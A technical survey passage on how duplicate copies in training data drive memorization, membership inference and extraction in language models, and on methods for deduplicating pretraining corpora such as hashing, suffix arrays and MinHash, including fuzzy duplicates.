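The number of copies at which leakage becomes detectable depends on the test. One sensitive test uses the model's loss, which is the average negative log probability of the text's tokens. A lower loss means the model assigns the text a higher probability. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies already had a significantly different loss from passages with none. Verbatim recall did not differ at four copies and only began to differ at 16.

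In models trained on 100 billion tokens, even a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on PopQA, which asks factual questions, and on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. A developer who wants valid test scores therefore can't allow any copies in the training data, though several might be acceptable in such a model if the goal is only to prevent word-for-word output.

Membership inference also becomes easier as the number of copies grows. The table gives the AUC for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, with loss alone as the score. The non-members are the texts with zero copies.

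| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Questions from MMLU, a knowledge test | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Wei and colleagues also tried three other scores, and the best result for single copies was 0.58. At 64 copies, nearly every member had a lower loss than every non-member. The curve is steepest between 4 and 64 copies, and a press release or template can easily appear that many times in a web corpus.

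These thresholds are specific to the models and corpora tested. They should be lower for larger models and higher for larger corpora, and current commercial models are much larger and trained on much more text. Verbatim recall also depends on prompt length, so the results don't support a general rule such as "fewer than 16 copies is safe".

### Texts memorized after one exposure

An AUC near 0.5 for single copies is an average, so a few single-copy texts could still be strongly memorized. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, two open models with published training data and many saved versions. They confirmed that most memorized text was repeated text. They then used deduplicated training data to study texts that appeared only once, early in training. To exclude simple texts, they discarded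 any that a compression program could shrink by more than 20%.

The researchers gave each saved version of a model 32 tokens of a text and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the true next 64 tokens. The count rose and fell for individual texts, but the average showed no trend over time. It should have risen if later training steadily erased early text. Most of the texts were never memorized. Of the rest, some seemed to be forgotten and then memorized again without the model training on them again, and others first appeared memorized thousands of steps after the model trained on them.

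Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization. They also found that adding small random changes to a model's parameters could make it reproduce text that it otherwise did not. An extraction test on the finished model can therefore miss text that the same model would produce after a little more training. The advice to place sensitive data early rests on the Hubble tests, which could have missed latent memorization because they examined only what the models revealed at the time.

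The evidence that these texts really occurred only once is weaker. The researchers counted a text as repeated only if it shared a run of at least 30 tokens with another training example. One of their examples is a website disclaimer advising readers to check product claims with the manufacturer. The standard wording the model reproduced is slightly shorter than 30 tokens, so many blogs could use it under their own names without being counted as repeats. Another example is an automated chat reply that directs a user to help channels in Spanish. In later versions of the model, the output moved towards a different wording of the same reply, as if the model had learned from other versions of it. These examples look more like altered copies than unique private texts.

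The finding that memorized text can disappear and return doesn't depend on this, because the researchers tracked the same texts over time. But the study provides less support for the claim that a model will retain a complex text after a single exposure. The Hubble experiment controlled the number of copies more tightly, and its average results for single copies were close to guessing. Neither result rules out that models memorize a few texts from one copy.

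### When copy counts predict memorization

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, provides another way to test how well copy counts explain memorization. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models on a million texts at a time and tried to predict which texts the models would memorize. A text counted as memorized if the fine-tuned model reproduced its next 50 tokens exactly and the original model did not.

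One predictor used the number of exact and near duplicates of a text in the fine-tuning data and how much the text could be compressed. Another used the original model's loss on the text, including how much the loss varied between tokens. The table shows each predictor's AUC for separating memorized texts from others, for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

| Fine-tuning data | AUC from copy counts and compressibility | AUC from the original model's loss |
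|---|---|---|
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Enron (emails) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics pages) | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| The Stack (computer code) | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Copy counts explain most of the memorization in the chats and much of it in the emails, where templates and forwarded messages are common. They explain little of it on FineWeb, where memorization is also much rarer. With duplicates set aside, Qwen memorized about one FineWeb text in 3,000, compared with one in 22 chats. Removing every duplicate from the fine-tuning set would therefore prevent much of the memorization of chats but could leave most of the memorization of ordinary web pages.

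A model may have seen a text before fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning data contains few copies of it. The researchers could check this for Pythia because its original training data, the Pile, is public. Some FineWeb texts already had a very low loss before fine-tuning, and the eight-token sequences in a typical text from this group occurred about 40,800 times in the Pile. For the other FineWeb texts, the typical figure was six or fewer. Part of the loss's predictive power may therefore come from repetition in the earlier training data, which the copy counts leave out.

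Among texts that were equally easy to learn, memorization was also linked to repetition within the fine-tuning data. Borkar and colleagues matched memorized texts with non-memorized ones by their starting loss and by how much one training step reduced it. Among the mathematics pages that Pythia learned quickly, the eight-token sequences in a typical memorized text occurred 4,700 times elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 35 times for a matched text that was not memorized. This count includes shared fragments as well as whole copies, so searching only for duplicate documents can understate the repetition.

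Larger models again memorized more. Across five Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorization rate by about 2.5 for chats and 6.8 for web pages. The largest model also memorized between 93% and 95% of the texts that the smallest one did. Testing a small model can therefore identify some of the texts at risk in a large one, but it will miss many others.

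### Why repetition leads to memorization

Training reduces a model's average loss over all the tokens it processes. A text with a hundred copies counts a hundred times in that average, so memorizing it lowers the loss more than memorizing a text that appears once. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed how strong this effect can be by training models on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them unique and 10% from repeating a small set of texts.

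When an 800-million-parameter model saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, its performance on new text fell to about that of a model half its size. The researchers explain this with rough arithmetic. The 800-million-parameter model normally has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model with half as many parameters has about 2.2. Perfectly memorized text has a loss of 0. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated 10% and becomes as weak as the smaller one on everything else. Its average loss is then:

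0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training can favor memorization even though the model becomes much worse at predicting new text. The same reasoning fits the dilution result, because a fixed number of copies contributes less to the average in a larger corpus.

Performance suffered most at an intermediate number of repetitions. Hernandez and colleagues hypothesize that when a large set of texts appears only twice, the model has neither the capacity nor enough exposures to memorize it, while a tiny set that appears thousands of times takes little capacity to memorize. Between these extremes, they suggest, the repeated set is small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity. Consistent with this, performance was worst at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

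Repetition also weakened models' ability to copy text from the prompt. In the test, models had to copy a paragraph that appeared several times in the prompt, which depends on a general copying procedure rather than memorized text. With 3% repeated data at the most harmful number of repetitions, models copied only as well as normal models a third of their size. On new text in general, the same repetition reduced their effective size by at most about 15%. Removing duplicates may therefore make a model more capable as well as less likely to leak its training data.

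The arithmetic doesn't explain why some texts need many copies and others few. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied this by comparing the directions in which different texts push a model's parameters. They examined Pythia models at many stages of training and divided memorized texts into those with more than five copies and those with five or fewer.

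For the texts with more than five copies, training on other data tended to push the parameters in the opposite direction and undo the memorization, and each new copy then restored some of it. For the rarer memorized texts, training on other data had almost no effect on average, so a few copies were enough. This fits the Hubble timing result, in which models forgot inserted texts once the copies stopped. Hernandez and colleagues likewise found that a model soon forgot most of its repeated text when they fine-tuned it on computer code.

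The comparison has a selection effect, however, because Eichin and colleagues chose texts that the finished models had memorized. A rare text that other data had overwritten would no longer be extractable, so the sample would exclude it. The results therefore show how some rare texts stay memorized, but not what fraction do. The study also used only 32 texts in each group and simulated training steps from saved models because the full record of the original training was unavailable.

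The overwriting weakened as the models grew, which may be one reason larger models memorize text from fewer copies. If this trend continues beyond the study's largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, a much larger model could retain text that a small one forgets between copies.

Researchers disagree about whether memorized text is stored in a specific part of the model. Eichin and colleagues set very few influential parameters to zero and stopped Pythia 1B from reproducing the memorized texts in their sample, with little change in its loss on other texts. Huang and colleagues found that reproducing memorized text relies on the model's general language abilities, and that methods for removing it after training often failed or made the model worse. One possible explanation for the difference is that the intervention blocks a shared route for recalling text but leaves the stored text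 in place, since disabling a single component was enough to stop the reproduction in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters.

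## How to find and remove exact and near-duplicate documents

A deduplication pipeline usually runs several searches, starting with the one that needs the least compute. The first removes pages with the same web address or identical text. Later searches find strings that recur in otherwise different pages and whole documents that nearly match. The settings of each search affect how many copies of a text remain in the training data.

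### Identical documents

Deduplication software usually normalizes documents before comparing them, for example by lowercasing the text and removing extra spaces, so that trivial differences don't hide a match. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* also replaces numbers in ordinary prose with a placeholder, so that templated pages that differ only in dates or prices match. It leaves code unchanged, because changing a constant can change what a program does. Numbers can matter in prose too, since two patients' test results may differ only in their numbers. The pipeline uses the normalized text only for matching and keeps the original for training.

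Repeated web addresses are easy to find. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that processes crawls in parts, records the address of every page it keeps, and drops those addresses from later parts. This method also drops pages whose content has changed between crawls, such as the front page of a newspaper. It misses copies on other sites, because they have different addresses.

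The next step is to compute a hash of each document's full text and keep one document per hash. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 128-bit hashes. Comparing documents within each crawl removed 24% of the total, and comparing them across all 104 crawls removed another 43%. Among 38.7 billion documents, the chance that at least one pair of different texts shares a 128-bit hash is about two in a billion billion, so accidental matches can be ignored in practice.

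A Bloom filter does a similar job in less memory, but makes some errors. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To record a document, the software applies several hash functions to it. Each function picks one position in the row, and the software sets the bit there to 1. To check another document, it looks up that document's positions. If any of those bits is still 0, the document has not been recorded before. If they are all 1, the document is probably a repeat, although other documents may have set the same bits by coincidence. Such a false positive deletes a unique document. Holding false positives to one in 100,000 takes about 24 bits per document, compared with 128 for the full hash.

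The filter can also store short word sequences instead of whole documents, which lets it catch near-duplicates. *FLUX* (2026) used such a filter on two crawls, reducing 602 billion tokens to 398 billion. In tests with target error rates from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹, the filter began to remove unique text when it had too few bits per sequence. *DataComp-LM* (2024) applied a similar filter to documents and paragraphs, and notes that it defines duplicates differently from a search for matching pairs. The filter compares a document with everything already processed, so it can delete a page whose sentences come from a dozen other pages, even if no single page resembles it.

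### Repeated strings

A suffix array finds any string that occurs more than once, wherever it begins. In this context, a suffix is everything from one position to the end of the text, not the 50-token target of an extraction test. The software sorts all the suffixes alphabetically. For "banana", the result is:

| Starting position | Suffix | Opening shared with the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | |
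| 4 | ana | a |
| 2 | anana | ana |
| 1 | banana | none |
| 5 | na | none |
| 3 | nana | na |

The array holds only the positions: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Suffixes that start with the same string end up next to each other, so the software can find every repeat by comparing each suffix with its neighbor. With a minimum length of three characters, it finds "ana", which begins at positions 2 and 4.

Lee and colleagues joined all the documents of a dataset into one sequence and searched it this way for repeats of at least 50 tokens. To choose this minimum, they measured how often strings of each length recur. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were common, and longer ones were much rarer. They inspected matches of 25 tokens, found no false positives, and doubled the length as a safety margin. Repeated passages of 25 to 49 tokens are therefore probably real copies, but they stay in the dataset. Ettinger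 and colleagues set their minimum at 500 bytes, or about 80 English words, so some longer copies stay in as well.

String searches can find repetition that document searches miss. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a drop-down menu listing the months, which occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl. The pages containing it had little else in common, so only an exact string search could identify it.

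The method needs a lot of storage. For the 350 gigabytes of C4, the array took up 1.5 terabytes, and Lee and colleagues spent almost 12 hours building it on a machine with 96 processor cores. Developers of larger corpora therefore usually split the data into parts, called shards, and search each one separately, but this misses matches between shards.

Ettinger and colleagues used 56 shards for this step. If documents are assigned to that many shards at random, two copies of a string have less than a 2% chance of landing in the same one. Of 100 copies of a string, about 47 would remain if each shard kept one copy, or about 17 if each shard deleted every copy of any string it found repeated. The second figure comes from a formula in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which gives the expected number of remaining copies as C(1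 − 1/N)^(C − 1) for C copies and N shards.

### Near-duplicate documents

To measure how similar two documents are, the software first cuts each one into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words or characters. The lighthouse sentence has 10 three-word shingles, and its fuzzy duplicate, "The old lighthouse at Hallan Point opened in 1871 and has 214 stairs", has 11. They share eight, such as "at hallan point", and together contain 13 distinct shingles. Their Jaccard similarity is the number shared divided by the number of distinct shingles, which is 8/13, or 0.62.

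Computing this for every pair is too slow for a large corpus. Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FOLD*, needed five days to compare every pair in a collection of only three million documents. A standard MinHash search took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates that the full comparison found. It works as follows:

1. Apply a hash function to every shingle in a document and keep only the smallest value.
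2. Repeat this with many different hash functions. The list of smallest values is the document's signature.
3. Cut the signature into bands, each containing the same number of values.
4. Treat two documents as a possible match if all the values in at least one band are identical.

The first step works because a hash function puts the shingles in an effectively random order. Each of the 13 shingles in the lighthouse example is equally likely to get the smallest value. The two sentences have the same smallest value when they share the shingle that gets it. They share eight of the 13, so the probability is 8/13, which is their Jaccard similarity. The fraction of matching values in two signatures is therefore an estimate of the similarity. With 64 hash functions and a true similarity of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.06.

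Banding removes the need to compare every pair of signatures, because the software can sort documents by the contents of each band and look only at those that fall together. Suppose two documents have similarity s, and each of r bands holds b values. The probability that one band matches completely is sᵇ, and the probability that all r bands fail to match is (1 − sᵇ)ʳ. The probability of a possible match is therefore:

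1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ

More values per band make a match less likely, and more bands make it more likely. Using many of both gives a sharper cutoff between similar and dissimilar pairs, but takes more computation and storage.

### What a threshold of 0.8 means

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 values. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, a collection of mathematical web pages, used 20 bands of 13. Ettinger and colleagues used 26 bands of 11. All three give 0.8 as their similarity threshold. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8 and aimed for 0.75. The table gives the probability that banding catches a pair.

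| True similarity | Lee and colleagues | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ettinger and colleagues | Penedo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | 3% | 9% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 18% | 41% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 68% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Out of 1,000 pairs with a similarity of exactly 0.8, the settings in Lee and colleagues would miss about five and those in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues about 320. The two pipelines use the number 0.8 differently. A common rule of thumb puts the threshold for r bands of b hashes at (1/r)^(1/b), the similarity at which a pair has roughly a 63% chance of matching. This gives 0.79 for the 20 bands of 13 in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and 0.74 for the 450 bands of 20 in Lee and colleagues, who deliberately made the banding loose and applied the 0.8 threshold afterwards. They computed the exact Jaccard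 similarity of each possible match and kept only pairs above 0.8 that also had an edit similarity above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 − E/L, where E is the number of token edits needed to turn one document into the other and L is the length of the longer one.

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026) takes this approach further, with 16 bands of 4 values that catch practically every pair with a similarity of 0.8 but also 64% of pairs at 0.5. An exact check then discards the pairs below 0.8, but it can't recover a pair that the banding missed.

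Shingle size also changes the measured similarity. Suppose someone copies a 100-word document and replaces three words that are far apart. If no shingle repeats within a document, the similarity is 0.83 with the three-word shingles of *SomaliWeb v1* and 0.73 with the five-word shingles of Lee and colleagues. The copy would therefore exceed a threshold of 0.8 only with the three-word shingles.

Developers should check the arithmetic before reusing published settings. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes 20 buckets (also called bands) of 450 hashes, while Penedo and colleagues describe the same pipeline as having 450 buckets of 20 hashes. With 20 buckets of 450, two pages with a similarity of 0.99 would match only about 20% of the time.

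### Clusters and the copy to keep

After finding the matching pairs, a pipeline usually groups them into clusters and keeps one document from each. Lee et al. and Penedo et al. both put documents A, B and C in the same cluster if A matches B and B matches C, even if A and C don't match.

A long chain of near-duplicates can link documents that have nothing in common. Suppose there are ten documents with 900 shingles each, and each document after the first copies the previous one but replaces 100 of the shingles that came from the first document with new ones. Neighboring documents share 800 of the 1,000 distinct shingles in the pair, so their similarity is 0.8. But the tenth document shares no shingles with the first, so a pipeline that keeps only the first loses all of the tenth's text.

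Ettinger and colleagues reduced this risk by rechecking the documents within each cluster. For clusters of fewer than 500 documents, they computed the exact similarity of every pair. For larger clusters, they used a much stricter banding scheme, with 200 bands of 31 values. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an edit-distance check that the developers sometimes skip for very long documents and highly repetitive clusters. They accept some false positives to keep the pipeline fast enough to run whenever new data arrives.

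Developers also differ on which copy to keep. Penedo and colleagues chose one at random, while the Beam pipeline ranks documents by source and quality. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled copy, as did *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024). In the Japanese corpus, fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 survived, so keeping the newest copy can greatly change the age of a corpus. Keeping the newest copy may also help with privacy, because a site may have corrected an error or removed someone's details since the earlier crawl, and a random choice could keep the old version.

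### Whole documents or passages

Lowering the similarity threshold would catch some pages that share only a passage, but it would also delete their unique text. Removing only the repeated passages keeps that text but can leave gaps in the documents.

*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* compares the effects on model quality. The Tencent researchers started with 6.28 trillion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. For each version of the data, they trained a model on about 295 billion tokens and averaged its scores on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

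| Treatment | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| Documents, then repeated strings within shards | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| Documents, then all but one copy of each passage | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| Documents, then passages above a variable limit | 905 billion | 52.90 |

Removing passages helped slightly, and keeping a single copy of each was worse than keeping several. But each model trained on a sample of 295 billion tokens, less than 5% of the original data, so a document with six copies in the full collection would rarely appear twice in the sample. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform if it trained on all the copies. The gain was larger on web pages containing code, where the model trained on more than half as many tokens as the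 corpus contained. Its average score on five tests rose from 37.98 to 41.40.

The variable limit in the last row of the table depends on how long a passage is and how often it occurs. The pipeline keeps only one copy of a passage of 512 characters or more. It may keep more copies of a shorter passage, since short passages may recur for legitimate reasons. Its formula keeps 10 copies of a 150-character passage that occurs 33 times, but only one if the passage occurs several hundred times. The pipeline also never deletes a stretch of fewer than 100 characters, to avoid breaking up documents. These rules make sense for quality but can be bad for privacy, because a name, address and phone number easily fit into 100 characters.

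Lee and colleagues found that deduplication didn't make models worse at predicting new text and sometimes made them better. Removing near-duplicate documents from C4 used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours but saved roughly 230 kilowatt-hours by shortening the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### One crawl or all of them

Penedo and colleagues found that removing duplicates across all 96 of their crawls hardly improved model performance, although they had expected it to give the best model. They began with the newest crawl and worked backwards, removing any page that matched one they had already kept. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. They then trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion of these tokens and compared it with one trained on data with no deduplication.

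To find out why, they trained one model on the text from a 2013 crawl that had survived the process and another on the text that had been removed, after deduplicating the removed text within that crawl. The model trained on the removed text was better. The surviving pages contained more advertising, lists of keywords and badly formatted text, plausibly because good pages tend to stay online and appear in later crawls too, while pages found only in an old crawl are often spam.

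Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave a clearly better model. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 copies can do harm. They also tried two lighter ways of removing duplicates across crawls, but both made the model worse. Keeping one page per web address removed 71.5% of the tokens, and keeping one copy of each line removed 77.8%.

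These experiments measured test scores, not memorization. The researchers also show why a short training run can hide the effect of duplicates. They simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurs 100 times. Almost every document in a sample of 1 billion tokens appeared only once, while most documents in a sample of 1 trillion appeared several times. A developer who trains on all of the data will therefore repeat documents far more often than these experiments did.

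A page that stayed online throughout could be in FineWeb up to 96 times, once per crawl. In the Hubble experiments, membership inference improved most between 4 and 64 copies, although with much smaller corpora. A choice that is good for test scores may therefore leave enough copies to make a text easy to detect or extract. FineWeb still contains many duplicates. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) selected its pages about manufacturing and removed about 80% of them with MinHash followed by a search for similar meaning. According to the Tencent figures, removing near-duplicate documents across FineWeb-Edu left only 16% of its tokens.

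Memory is another reason to limit the search. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) notes that developers most often deduplicate each source separately, which misses overlap between sources. Searching across all of SlimPajama's sources took up to 1.4 terabytes of memory. *FLUX* reports that a single Bloom filter was enough for two crawls, but that covering all 116 available crawls would require splitting the work.

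Recent corpora differ in how much of the data is searched for duplicates at once. The Index SLM and Beam pipelines compare documents across the whole collection. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, deduplicates each of its collections separately. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact duplicates across all crawls, but split the data into 32 shards and searched for near-duplicates only within each shard. If documents were assigned to shards at random, almost nine of every ten near-duplicates of a page would remain on average. A claim of "global deduplication" may therefore apply to only one step of a pipeline.

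### Putting copies back

Some developers treat the number of copies as useful information, because people may copy good pages more often than bad ones. *Fine PT-PT Web* keeps one document from each cluster and gives it a weight that increases with the cluster's size. It caps the weight for very large clusters, which are usually spam or boilerplate. Training with these weights repeats the documents that had the most copies.

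Ettinger and colleagues also regard a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality. They still removed the copies, but then repeated the documents they rated best, which put many copies back. Their collection of computer code grew from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion in the final training data, an average of three copies. A collection of mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion to 152 billion, or about four and a half copies. Those pages came from Common Crawl, so some may also have been in the general web data.

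*Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes deduplicating data to prevent memorization, then deliberately repeating valuable data. A quality score doesn't measure whether a text is private or under copyright, and a well-written article may be more likely to be repeated than a spam page. Anyone assessing leakage risk should therefore count copies in the final training data, including repeats across epochs, rather than in the deduplicated collection it came from.

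### Adding new data later

New crawls arrive regularly, and searching the entire corpus for duplicates each time takes a lot of compute. An incremental system instead keeps an index of earlier documents and compares new ones with it. *LSHBloom* (2024) estimates that a conventional MinHash index for five billion documents would take 277 terabytes, and uses Bloom filters to shrink it. The developer has to choose the size of these filters in advance, and the system mistakenly deletes more unique documents if the corpus outgrows them.

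*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) stores a 64-bit code for each band in sorted files on disk. With 16 bands, this takes 128 bytes per document, or 640 gigabytes for five billion documents. In a test with artificial codes, the system indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute signatures. The company Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion real documents.

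FOLD, a method by Bore and colleagues, uses a graph that links similar documents. For each new document, it follows the links to find the four nearest neighbors and rejects the document if any of them has a similarity of at least 0.7. With 30 million documents, FOLD found 94% to 97% of the duplicates that a standard MinHash search found, and was up to eight times as fast. Since the standard search found 92% of near-duplicates in the smaller test, FOLD may find less than 90% of the total. Its graph also has to stay in memory. FOLD's code wasn't available, so Yang and colleagues tested a similar graph, which exceeded their memory limit of 900 gibibytes before reaching 450 million documents.

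Both systems keep whichever copy arrives first, so the result depends on the order of the data. This matters when a developer later has to withdraw a dataset, for example after a copyright complaint. PUFFER can remove a dataset from its index in two milliseconds to about six minutes, depending on how far the system has merged the files. But to recover documents that it rejected for matching the withdrawn dataset, the developer has to process the affected data again.

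PUFFER also keeps the codes of documents that it rejected for matching earlier datasets, because it may need them after a withdrawal. It can therefore reject a new document for resembling one that isn't in the corpus. Yang and colleagues avoid building large chained clusters, but this rule can still link documents indirectly across several datasets.

### Signs that deduplication has gone wrong

Broken documents are the easiest failure to see. A suffix array can match a string that starts or ends mid-sentence, and deleting it joins two unrelated pieces of text. A developer who reads a random sample before and after deletion may find pages that begin mid-sentence, headings with nothing under them, or code with missing brackets. The Tencent method reduces this damage by cutting only at natural boundaries, such as the ends of lines and sentences, and by keeping code blocks whole. Ettinger and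 colleagues found that deletion left short scraps of text between the deleted strings, so they removed an entire stretch of text if it began and ended with repeated strings and those strings covered at least 80% of it.

Lost attribution is harder to notice because the remaining text still reads well. Counting bylines, source credits and licence notices before and after deduplication would reveal the loss. The 50-token minimum protects most short credits, but not a long notice that includes the author's name.

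To find chained clusters, a developer can compute the exact similarity of randomly chosen pairs within the largest clusters. If many pairs fall far below the threshold, the clustering has probably joined unlike texts. Removing a correctly matched document can also delete information. In C4, Lee and colleagues found two pages with an edit similarity of almost exactly 0.8 that compared prices for different procedures at different hospitals. Keeping only one page removes the other hospital from that part of the data.

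The finished corpus doesn't show which documents were wrongly deleted, so a developer has to test the deduplication method for this error. Yang and colleagues ran documents they knew were unique through LSHBloom and counted how many it rejected. A developer can measure missed duplicates by planting canaries before deduplication, with a known number of changes in each copy.

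## Altered passages that deduplication leaves behind

A search for shared 50-token strings can miss a copy of a 100-token passage in which only two tokens have changed, because the changes can leave no unchanged run longer than 33 tokens. This matters for leakage only if a model learns the original passage from such altered copies, known as fuzzy duplicates. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (*Nature Communications*, January 2026), Igor Shilov, Matthieu Meeus and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye of Imperial College London found that models do learn from fuzzy duplicates, often nearly as much as from exact ones. They call this mosaic memory, because the model pieces a passage together from overlapping copies.

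### Measuring a fuzzy duplicate against an exact one

The researchers used Llama 2 7B to generate 200 canaries of 100 tokens each and chose half of them at random for training. For each chosen canary, they made nine altered copies and inserted these and the original at random places in a public-domain book. The 100 books totaled 8.8 million tokens.

They then trained each of four finished models on the books for one epoch, which is called continued pretraining. The models were GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, which have roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. They ran a membership test on the 200 original canaries and computed the AUC. To score each canary, they divided the trained model's loss on it by Llama 2 7B's loss on it, which corrects for canaries that are easy to predict.

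The AUC also depends on the model and the learning rate, so it doesn't directly show how much the altered copies contributed. The researchers therefore repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies of each canary and recorded the AUC each time. This let them convert any AUC into ν, the number of exact copies that would produce it. The exact duplicate equivalent is then:

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

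The formula subtracts 1 from both numbers because the original canary is always in the training data. In one run with GPT-Neo, the original and nine altered copies, each with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced, produced the same AUC as 6.36 exact copies. The nine altered copies contributed as much as 5.36 exact ones, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60. A value of 1 means that a fuzzy duplicate contributes as much as an exact copy, and 0 means that it contributes nothing.

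### Replaced, inserted and reordered tokens

The table gives the averages of five runs with GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Tokens replaced in each of the nine copies | AUC | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ten exact copies) | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 100 (only the original is left) | 0.61 | 0 |

The other models gave similar results. With 10 tokens replaced, ρ ranged from 0.60 for Gemma to 0.65 for GPT-Neo, and with 50 replaced it ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. In further tests with GPT-Neo, ρ hardly changed when the membership score or learning rate was different, or when the canaries were nonsense. It also made little difference whether the nine copies had the same positions changed or different ones.

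The replacement words in the table fit the context. Using random words instead lowered ρ from 0.65 to 0.54 at 10 replacements. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from prompts, gives a figure of about 0.8 for fuzzy duplicates in general, but in these tests a copy reached 0.8 only if about 5% or less of it had changed.

Inserting tokens lowered ρ less. When the researchers split a canary into 20-token blocks, ρ was 0.83 with one random token between blocks and 0.70 with ten. Some of this comes from the blocks themselves, since ρ was 0.48 when they were scattered separately across the training data. The rest must come from the model learning the order of the blocks despite the random tokens between them. The researchers suggest that the model learns to mostly ignore the inserted tokens, but they have not tested this explanation.

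Reordering had a larger effect. Shuffling short blocks so that a tenth of all token pairs were in the opposite order lowered ρ to about 0.53. Further shuffling lowered it only slowly. With 10-token blocks and half of the pairs reversed, ρ was 0.44, compared with 0.31 for scattered blocks. Paraphrases contributed less than lightly edited copies.

### Extraction

The researchers also tested extraction by giving two GPT-Neo models the first 50 tokens of each canary and comparing the greedy continuation with the true one. They scored each comparison with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1.

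| Copies in the training data | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| One exact copy | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| One exact copy and nine with 50 tokens replaced | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| One exact copy and nine with 10 tokens replaced | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| One exact copy and nine with 1 token replaced | 0.149 | 0.276 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.175 | 0.308 |

The extraction results agree with the membership test for lightly altered copies. Nine copies with 10 tokens replaced clearly made the canary easier to extract, and the effect was larger in the larger model. Copies with half their tokens replaced had no effect on extraction in the smaller model and little in the larger one, although the membership test still detected their influence. The extraction scores varied widely between canaries. Even with ten exact copies, the models reproduced only four or five canaries in 100 word for word.

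### Fuzzy duplicates in a deduplicated corpus

The researchers next looked for fuzzy duplicates in SlimPajama, a training corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which cut the text by about half. They compared only whole documents, however, and more than 700,000 passages of 100 tokens still occurred at least 1,000 times each.

The team picked 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each, leaving out trivial ones such as long rows of spaces. They compared these with every 100-token stretch in a random 5% of the corpus and scaled up the counts. On average, a passage with 1,000 exact copies also had about 4,000 fuzzy duplicates within an edit distance of 14 tokens, and more than 20,000 within 50.

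Many of the altered passages come from templates. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, share almost the same text and differ only in the name and a few facts. Other altered passages include excerpts from books and software licences with small formatting differences. According to Biderman and colleagues, when a model seems to have memorized a text from one exposure, it has often reconstructed the text from a template.

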